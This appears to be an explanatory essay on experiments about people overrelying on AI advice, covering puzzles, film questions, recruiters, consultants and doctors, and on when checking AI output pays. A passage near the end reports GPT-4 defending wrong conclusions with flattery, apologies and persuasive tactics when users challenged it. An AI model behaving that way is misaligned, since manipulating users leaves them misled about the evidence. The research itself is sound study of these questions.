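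| | No chatbot | Chatbot users, chatbot right | Chatbot users, chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

The time limit lowered accuracy everywhere, but it did not make people consult the chatbot more often or believe it more readily. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it.

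Rewards with feedback led people to reject 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, up from 20.0%, and to accept 92.2% of the right ones, up from 87.6%. Greater suspicion alone would not have reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Rewards and feedback also improved people's unaided work. Among all participants in the rewarded group, accuracy was 64.2% on the puzzle without the chatbot and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of 18.7 percentage points, compared with a loss of 11.7 points in the unrewarded group. The difference between these losses could be due to chance, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the loss.

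Because Shaw and Nave introduced the reward and the feedback together, their results don't show which of the two mattered. Immediate feedback is hard to get in consulting; in the dishwasher case, feedback came after the client had built the warehouse.

In this experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle. A rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right. But people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so their confidence gave them little help in telling whether it had misled them on a given puzzle.

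People who said they trusted AI were the most affected by whether it was right. In the first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Across the three experiments combined, the chatbot's errors had less effect on people with a high need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thought) and on people who did well on a two-minute intelligence test. In the time-pressure experiment, however, intelligence did not predict who followed the chatbot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a questionnaire on general susceptibility to persuasion and also found that a low need for cognition had the clearest link with being persuaded.

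### Surrender, offloading and automation bias

Many psychologists divide thinking into fast intuition, or System 1, and slow deliberation, or System 2. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3 outside the brain and distinguish two ways of using it. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over a limited task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when someone uses a calculator. In cognitive surrender, the person gives up that control too. The analyst gave up control when he asked the model for the size of the market and copied its answer. He would have been offloading if he had worked out that he needed the number of kitchens, the price of a machine and its lifetime, and had asked the model for those three figures.

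Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias, an older term that they use for specific errors, such as those Skitka's students made in the flight simulation. They use surrender for a broader disposition to depend on the AI, in which deliberate thinking stops altogether.

Shaw and Nave measured surrender across all the puzzles on which people had consulted the chatbot and it had given a wrong answer. People followed that answer on 73.2% of these puzzles, which counted as surrender. On 19.7% they rejected it and found the right one, which counted as offloading. On the other 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. With rewards and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%. With the time limit, offloading fell to 6.2%, mostly because people who rejected the wrong answer more often failed to find the right one.

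Shaw and Nave use these labels to infer a mental process from an outcome. Someone who studied the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, while someone who opened the chatbot, ignored it and solved the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded. The experiments directly measure overreliance, but not how much thinking went into it. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person.

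*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the distinction to students' work on maths problems. Generative AI reduced both the time they spent and how much they learned, whereas calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had saved time without a similar decline in what people retained. The paper attributes the difference to surrender, but this is again an inference from results, since the data do not show what the students were thinking.

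### Giving up "I don't know"

The analyst could also have told his manager that he had no reliable figure, an option that Shaw and Nave did not study. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less likely to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and let them decline to answer any question.

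The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. If the model had been reliable, it would have been sensible for people to follow its answers and say "I don't know" less often. Because its answers were almost always wrong, the researchers could rule out that people were delegating to a tool that worked well.

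The participants, however, did not know that the source was bad. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so a person used to such models had some reason to believe the advice. The experiment shows that deferring to the AI did harm, but deferring may still have been reasonable given what people knew.

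In the first experiment, people could query the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The later experiments used stored answers. When there were stakes, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. In the fourth and fifth experiments (numbered 3 and 4 below), a reminder of the stakes appeared on screen with every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer also appeared without anyone asking for it.

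| Experiment | People | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
| 2, no stakes | 812 in all | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 2, stakes | | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| 3, no stakes | 843 in all | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 3, stakes | | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
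| 4, no stakes | 853 in all | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| 4, stakes | | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

People with AI answered almost every question but got fewer right. In Experiment 2 without stakes, wrong answers rose from 55 to 89 per 100 questions. About half of the increase came from people who would otherwise have abstained, and the rest from people who would have been right. Advice usually has less influence. A research review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards it.

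Many people seem to have simply copied the AI's answers. Two of the 18 stored answers, a green turtle and a white football kit, arguably counted as right under the researchers' marking rules, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 11% on average. People who had AI and no stakes scored close to that, at 9.2% over the three experiments.

Only Experiment 2 measured confidence. Without stakes, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With stakes, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

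The researchers had predicted that stakes would make people abstain more and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. In Experiment 3, for example, stakes raised abstention by 8.9 percentage points without AI and by 6.2 with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In relative terms, abstention rose much more among people with AI, from 1.7% to 7.8%, but it remained far below the level among people without AI.

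Financial stakes had a larger effect on accuracy. People who could ask AI for advice did so less often when money was at stake (in Experiment 2, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4), and they got more answers right in every experiment with stakes.

The confidence ratings suggest that stakes did so little to increase abstention because people with AI had few doubts about their answers. At these stakes, answering makes money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI and stakes were 73.5% confident on average, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. In fact, they lost an average of about 6.4 cents per question under the payment rule, compared with 1.2 cents for people without AI.

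How often people abstained may partly reflect how much effort they made, though. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", and some people earning 30 pence for the whole task may have left a question blank to save effort. When an AI supplies an answer, it is easy to fill in the box.

### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

A person who feels surer after using an AI may have gained confidence in the AI, in themselves or in both. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured the two separately. People planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat and rated their confidence before and after each one. In the first experiment, 200 people could ask to see a plan by GPT-4, and they did for 81% of the events. Those with more confidence in the AI and less in themselves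 asked more often.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving advice raised confidence in the AI. The researchers conclude that it also raised self-confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average self-confidence after the task, adjusted for initial self-confidence, did not differ between the groups. The researchers base their conclusion on an interaction between advice and initial confidence that barely reached statistical significance. When people later planned another event without advice, having received it earlier had no measurable effect on either kind of confidence.

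Shaw and Nave asked people how much they trusted AI after the puzzles, when the chatbot had already advised many of them. Trust may have led people to follow the chatbot, but following it may also have increased their trust.

The researchers deleted three important steps from each plan that GPT-4 supplied. People who saw these plans included 17.9% of the deleted steps in their own, while people who worked alone included 24.7%. By GPT-4's scoring, the plans of people who saw the advice were still more complete overall, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer compared with 43.5%. So people had good reason to feel that the advice had helped, and nothing in it showed them what was missing.

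### From the laboratory to the office

The experiments with puzzles and film questions can't show how often people at work accept wrong answers, because the experimenters decided how often the AI would be wrong. The share of all answers that are wrong and accepted equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers that people follow. If people follow 80% of wrong answers, they would accept 40 errors per 100 consultations with a chatbot that is wrong half the time, and 4 with one that is wrong 5% of the time.

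But that 80% may depend on how often the model is wrong. People who rarely see a model make mistakes have less reason to doubt it, so they might follow an even larger share of a better model's wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues say the main case they have not tested is advice that is usually correct.

The participants were also lay people with little money at stake. A consultant who could lose a client might read more carefully, and one who had spent years on kitchen equipment would probably know that a dishwasher lasts about ten years. The finding that self-rated knowledge did not help people judge a model's answers is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because few of those people were experts in any subject they were asked about.

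People at work can also look things up. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether their participants used any. The analyst could have phoned a kitchen supplier to ask how often restaurants buy a new machine.

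## Why people stop checking, and why some checks fail

Calling a kitchen supplier would have taken the analyst perhaps 15 minutes. Nobody can do that for every sentence a language model writes, so people have to decide which answers are worth checking.

### When a check pays

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss the checker will bear if the error gets through (now in money), and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, for the errors the check misses, plus *c*. Checking is therefore cheaper when

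*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes $20 of a worker's time and finds 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs $5,000. The check pays if *p* is above 20 / (0.8 × 5,000), or 0.5%. But employees seldom bear the full cost of a mistake. If this worker bears only a tenth of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus, his own *L* is $500 and his threshold is 5%.

| Chance that the answer is wrong | Total cost without a check | Total cost with a check | Cheaper overall | Cheaper for a worker who bears a tenth |
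|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $20 | $24 | Skip | Skip |
| 2% | $100 | $40 | Check | Skip |
| 4% | $200 | $60 | Check | Skip |
| 6% | $300 | $80 | Check | Check |

At an error rate of 2%, the worker skips a check that would have saved $60 overall, because the check would take $20 of his time and reduce his own expected loss by only $8. Telling him the true error rate would not change his decision, but making him bear more of the loss might. This is one reason the rule also matters for liability.

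When the AI's error rate is 0.4%, skipping the check is the right choice for everyone, so an unchecked answer doesn't by itself show overtrust. A worker overtrusts the AI if he believes the error rate is 0.4% when it is really 2%. A manager who sees only the skipped check can't tell whether the worker judged the risk correctly, misjudged it, or knew about it and didn't care.

In the dishwasher case, a €20 phone call with the same 80% chance of finding the error would have been worth making if the chance of a wrong figure was above 1 in 240,000. Even if the analyst personally stood to lose only €6,000, the threshold would have been about 0.4%. Few people who thought about it would expect a chatbot's market estimates to be wrong that rarely, so he should have phoned.

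### Better tools, fewer checks

When a tool improves enough, a sensible person stops checking it, and more errors may then get through than before. Suppose the error rate falls from 0.6% to 0.4% and the worker bears the whole loss from any error. While he was checking, 0.12% of answers were wrong and got past him. After he stops, the full 0.4% get through, but he is still better off because his total cost per answer falls from $26 to $20.

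The worker who bears a tenth of the loss stops checking when the error rate falls from 6% to 4%, and the total cost per answer rises from $80 to $200. In this simple model, a better tool does harm overall only if the checker bears too little of the loss or misjudges the risk.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) presents a more formal version. A recruiter sees a machine's score for a job candidate and can either follow it or make an effort that reveals the truth. He makes the effort only if the chance that the score misleads him outweighs the effort, which is the rule above with *d* and *L* both set to 1. He is always right if the machine is useless, because he always makes the effort, and also if it is perfect, because he follows it. In between, he sometimes follows a wrong score, so his accuracy first falls and then rises as the machine improves.

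Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick out candidates with good mathematical ability, which an international skills test had already measured. He randomly assigned them no AI or one of three AI tools, told them how accurate their tool was, and let them practise with feedback. The table gives results for the last 32 applications, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

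| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Right decisions if they had followed all advice | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than everyone else. The experiment became known instead for the result that the worse tool led to better decisions. Recruiters' accuracy differed by one percentage point between the 75% and 85% tools, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference reached the edge of statistical significance only on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were.

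Later accounts have made the result sound stronger. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) calls it "clear and striking". A popular book by Ethan Mollick reported that recruiters with the good AI did worse than those with no AI, when in fact they did slightly better.

Collins (2024) worked out the percentages for the two imperfect tools in *Human-AI collaboration* and draws nearly the opposite lesson. Recruiters with the 85% tool would have gained more than ten points by accepting all its answers, so their main mistake was relying on it too little. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent 50% longer on each application and did about as well as they would have by accepting everything. Collins also points out that the instructions described the better tool more favorably, so the wording may have mattered more than the stated accuracy. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would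 replicate but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

The time result is narrower than the title suggests. Recruiters with the 85% tool were not measurably quicker than recruiters with no AI, and all the groups opened about the same number of sections of each application. Knowing that their tool was mediocre made recruiters slow down, but there is little sign that a good tool made them more careless than having no AI.

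### Rare errors are harder to see

So far *d* has stayed at 80%, but it tends to fall when *p* falls. Papesh and Goldinger ran an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. People missed 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched and nearly 50% when only 10% were, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. Mismatches became five times rarer, but the share of all pairs in which people caught one fell by a factor of 7.5, from 37.5% to about 5%.

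Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that it has proved hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of the cases these professionals check contain what they are looking for.

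Some of these misses come from reasonable guesses. Suppose an odd phrase is four times as likely to appear in a wrong answer as in a right one. If half of all answers are wrong, an answer with that phrase has an 80% chance of being wrong. If one answer in 200 is wrong, the chance is only about 2%, and a busy reader will probably let it pass. Inattention is another cause, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* presents it as the main one. These experiments used images, though, and a reader of a market report has to notice a missing step in an argument, which may be harder at any error rate.

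### What workers report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. For each example, the workers said whether they had thought critically, which included checking the output. They reported thinking critically less often when they were more confident in the AI, and more often when they were more confident in themselves.

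Their reasons for not checking match the terms of the rule fairly well. Some did not think a check was needed (a low *p*). Some knew too little about the subject to improve on the answer (a low *d*). They were also less careful with tasks they saw as routine or low-stakes (a low *L*). Microsoft Research, where most of the authors work, says that people naturally evaluate answers more thoroughly when the stakes are higher.

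Time pressure raises *c*. ScienceBlog's *AI Tools Make Workers Less Critical, More Confident, Microsoft Study Finds* quotes a salesperson who risked dismissal for missing a daily quota and so didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". The salesperson may have judged accurately how often the AI was wrong.

The survey measured what people remembered and were willing to report, and nobody compared their accounts with their work. People who check less find fewer errors, so confidence in the AI may also be a result of not checking. Less critical thinking does not always mean overreliance, because the confident workers may have been using AI for tasks it does well.

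### What people do on screen

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, mostly students, who used GPT-4 to help them rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in GPT-4's answers, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance by how many of these errors ended up in the finished work. For the rankings, they measured it by how much worse people did with the model than without it.

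A program grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups that went with high or low overreliance. They found five patterns:

| Behaviour | Low overreliance | High overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One to three times a minute, often with edits afterwards | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without edits |
| Starting the task | Read the instructions or article first | No such pattern |
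| Consulting the answer | Read it, then ranked the items alone | Returned to it for each item |
| Editing | Changed particular words and sentences | Moved large blocks of text |
| Doubting the answer | No such pattern | Paused, questioned the model, then accepted its answer |

Copying is a sign of overreliance partly because pasting a paragraph that contains a false admission price puts that price in the itinerary unless the person removes it. Reading the article first is more informative because it happens before the person has accepted anything.

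There is still too little evidence to build software that warns people when they are relying too much on AI. Liu and colleagues say they don't have enough data for a predictive model. The program found 154 groups of similar activity, but only 18 passed the researchers' tests and were associated with clearly high or low overreliance. Each task also had a 15-minute limit, so people who pasted without reading may have been short of time rather than trusting the AI.

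### Checks that miss the error

If the analyst had checked the €400 million figure by looking up both inputs and redoing the multiplication, he would have found nothing wrong. This kind of check has a *d* of almost zero when the error is a missing step. Comparing the answer with the number of machines sold last year would have exposed the error at once.

People who supervise AI agents make the same mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software by itself. They felt confident but missed faults that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

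Experts miss many errors even when their task is to judge the AI's output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and also objected to 10% of the correct assessments. In the $20 example, lowering *d* from 80% to 44% raises the threshold from 0.5% to 0.9%. If each false alarm also costs $50, the threshold rises to about 1.1%.

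A clearer display does not necessarily make people's checks more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In terms of the rule, the display lowered *c* and left *d* unchanged. That is a gain, unless the extra confidence leads people to skip other checks.

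Adding a second reader helps less if both readers overlook the same things. Two people who each catch half of all errors together catch 75% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same low rate of errors in the same setting tend to make similar mistakes. The consulting manager read the same persuasive explanation as the analyst, so his review was far from independent.

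A separate AI reviewer might catch some of what people miss. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several systems on ten research papers containing 100 planted errors. All the systems had trouble finding errors of omission, and seven errors were not found by any of them. In a similar study by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, the best configuration found 71.6% of planted errors. The ten-paper test did not count false alarms, so we can't tell from its results how much time people would lose checking them.

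### Asking the model to check itself

The easiest check is to ask the model whether it is sure. If it answered wrongly because it lacked a fact or used a poor method, it still lacks the fact or may well use the same method again. It also tends to write text that fits its earlier answer, as Steyvers and colleagues suggested.

Suppose, in the $20 example, that asking the model costs almost nothing and exposes 10% of its errors. At an error rate of 2%, the expected cost per answer is $100 without any check, $90 after asking the model and $40 after an outside check. Asking the model is better than not checking at all, but it does harm if the worker skips the phone call because the model's reply was reassuring.

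A study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues found that the model's reply can make matters worse. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and then tried to validate its answers. The full study included 244 consultants, according to Stackpole (2026) in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*.

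The researchers classified how the model responded to questions and objections across 4,339 prompts. It typically began by adding statistics that supported its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of greater care, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges produced a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. A consultant who read the replies as fresh analysis would have thought the evidence for the answer was growing, although the model was only defending it.

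Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently. Downes also doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that defends its recommendation may be doing what a competent consultant would do. A count of persuasive tactics also doesn't measure how many consultants the model persuaded.

In Liu and colleagues' equipment-ranking task, nine people fit a pattern of pausing and then questioning the model, and all nine showed high overreliance. One of them explained the disagreement to the model and reported that "it convinced me". These people had noticed that something might be wrong, but they raised their doubts with the same model that had made the error. The researchers had instructed the model to justify its false rankings, so the result shows how people may respond when a model defends its wrong answers, but not how often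 models do this.

A model that abandons right answers as readily as wrong ones when a user objects is no better as a check, because the user can't tell from the change whether the first answer was wrong. Asking again in a new conversation avoids some of this problem, and the double-checking safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested did reduce wrong answers. But a model can make the same mistake twice. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat.

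### Whether the ability to check decays

Bainbridge expected operators to lose the skills they needed to step in. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

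The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. If adenomas were equally common in both groups, the doctors' chance of finding one fell by about a fifth. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. A fall of that size would reduce *d* from 80% to about 63% in the $20 example.

Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest before AI, as one would expect if those earlier rates had been partly luck.

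The period was also unusual because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may therefore have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each search took. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, presents that study's results as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from such systems.

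Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system to mark the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without it. Such a habit might be easy to reverse. But a junior analyst who has asked a language model for every market estimate since his first week may never have learned to make one himself.

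## When a person with AI does worse than a person alone

A junior analyst who can't estimate the size of a market on his own may do better with a language model. He accepts some of its wrong answers, but he also gets right answers he would not have found himself. He does better overall if he gains more from the right answers than he loses from the wrong ones, and worse if he loses more.

### The break-even point

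Let *a* be the share of questions that the AI answers correctly. A person's average accuracy with AI is then

*a* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, in which a chatbot gave right or wrong answers to puzzles at random, these two accuracies were 71.0% and 31.5%. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Access to the chatbot therefore raises average accuracy when

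*a* > (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 36%

| How often the AI is right | Accuracy with AI | Change from 45.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39.4% | −6.4 points |
| 36% | 45.7% | about 0 |
| 50% | 51.3% | +5.5 points |
| 90% | 67.1% | +21.3 points |

Overreliance on AI can be common even when AI does more good than harm. When people consulted a chatbot that was right about puzzles only 40% of the time, they followed about four in five of its wrong answers. The chatbot was worse at the puzzles than they were, but it would still have helped them a little on average.

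The calculation holds the two accuracies fixed, although people may check a better AI less often.

People who are good at a task need a better AI before it helps them. In the third experiment, the chatbot was right about half the time. People without rewards or feedback solved 42.4% of puzzles alone and 49.6% with the chatbot. People with rewards and feedback solved 64.2% alone and 63.3% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For people to do as well with the chatbot as alone, it would need to be right about 31% of the time for the unrewarded group and 53% for the rewarded group.

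An average can also hide harm on particular tasks. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on 80% of a firm's tasks, but only 20% of the time on the rest. If the staff behaved like the people in the first experiment, their average accuracy would rise from 45.8% to 61.5%, but their accuracy on the second kind of task would fall to 39.4%. Staff who knew which tasks to do alone would average 62.8%, which is only slightly higher, but the difference could cost a lot of money if the second kind of task includes the estimate a client uses to size a warehouse.

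Real errors also differ from the chatbot's, which were random. A wrong answer does the most damage on a question that the analyst would have answered correctly by himself, so a model that fails mainly on questions he would have got wrong anyway does little damage.

### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included a task of this last kind. It took place in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The work was realistic and the consultants had something at stake, because the firm told supervisors who the top 20% were, and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counted towards their bonuses.

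About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The others worked on a brand strategy case. The researchers randomly assigned consultants in both groups to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
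| Shoe: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Strategy: right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Strategy: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Strategy: coherence, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe task, consultants with AI were also about 25% faster. Product and industrial design students with footwear experience later regraded the work and found an even larger improvement. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), consultants who had scored in the lower half on a first task without AI improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. Part of that gap may be luck, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without AI.

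In the strategy case, consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and all the material. The dishwasher estimate failed similarly, since its numbers were correct but one fact was missing.

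Among consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand. The share was 19 percentage points lower in the two AI groups combined. Since consultants could do the task without AI, the Harvard institute blames overreliance for the drop. Most consultants with AI still chose the right brand, though, so copying was far from universal.

The prompting overview seems to have made performance worse, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). Consultants who received the overview also finished about five minutes sooner, so it might have encouraged them to rely on GPT-4 for more of the work.

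The coherence scores suggest that a manager would have trouble catching these errors. The graders, who were other consultants and business students, did not know which brand was right. They gave wrong recommendations written without AI an average of 5.3 out of 10. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher, or roughly 7, after adjusting for differences between consultants. Right recommendations written without AI scored 6.0. A manager who judged the reports by coherence would, on average, have preferred the wrong ones written with AI to the right ones written without it. The 5.3 average comes from only about 20 people, but AI also raised the coherence of right recommendations, so its general effect on presentation is well supported.

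The experiment shows that access to AI can make professionals worse at their own work, even when they have a reason to do it well and are free to ignore the AI. It can't show how often this happens to consultants, because it had only one strategy case, which the researchers designed and pretested so that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would struggle.

### What newer models change

The consultants with AI used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on either side of it. They add that a new model may move any given task to the helpful side. A model from late 2026 might well identify the details in the interviews, and consultants who followed it would then do better than consultants working alone, but the published results don't test this.

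Newer models have also greatly improved doctors' results on hard cases, including cases where the model did much better than the doctors. But the most accurate model on the AA-Omniscience test in October 2026 still answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and a firm can't tell from an overall score which of its own tasks will produce such errors.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers have run more experiments on wrong advice in medicine than in consulting. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a trial they ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources.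 For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received the altered ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. Doctors' leading diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

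The 14-point loss depends heavily on the researchers' decision to make half the advice wrong. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, doctors' scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. If the AI's errors were just as harmful but affected only one case in 20, the doctors' average score would be 1.4 points lower than with an AI that never erred.

Both groups had AI, so the trial doesn't show that doctors did worse than they would have done alone. They may even have done better. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier trial led by Qazi in which doctors who had taken an AI course scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The cases may have differed in difficulty, so comparing the two trials is only suggestive.

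The trial also doesn't show that training is useless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had taken the course, and that untrained doctors might have done even worse. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues have since tested whether warning signals reduce the damage.

Researchers had found the same weakness in radiologists. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

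| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. Even they gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In the study, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

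In a smaller experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. The AI misled readers by failing to mark a cancer, not by giving them a wrong reason, just as a missing alert misled the students in Skitka's flight simulation.

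### Whether wrong human advice does the same

In a reply to Qazi and colleagues' trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong advice from a person does the same damage as wrong advice from an AI, and that uniform scepticism towards AI is the wrong remedy. An experiment in Sánchez's review supports the first claim. Researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and the doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

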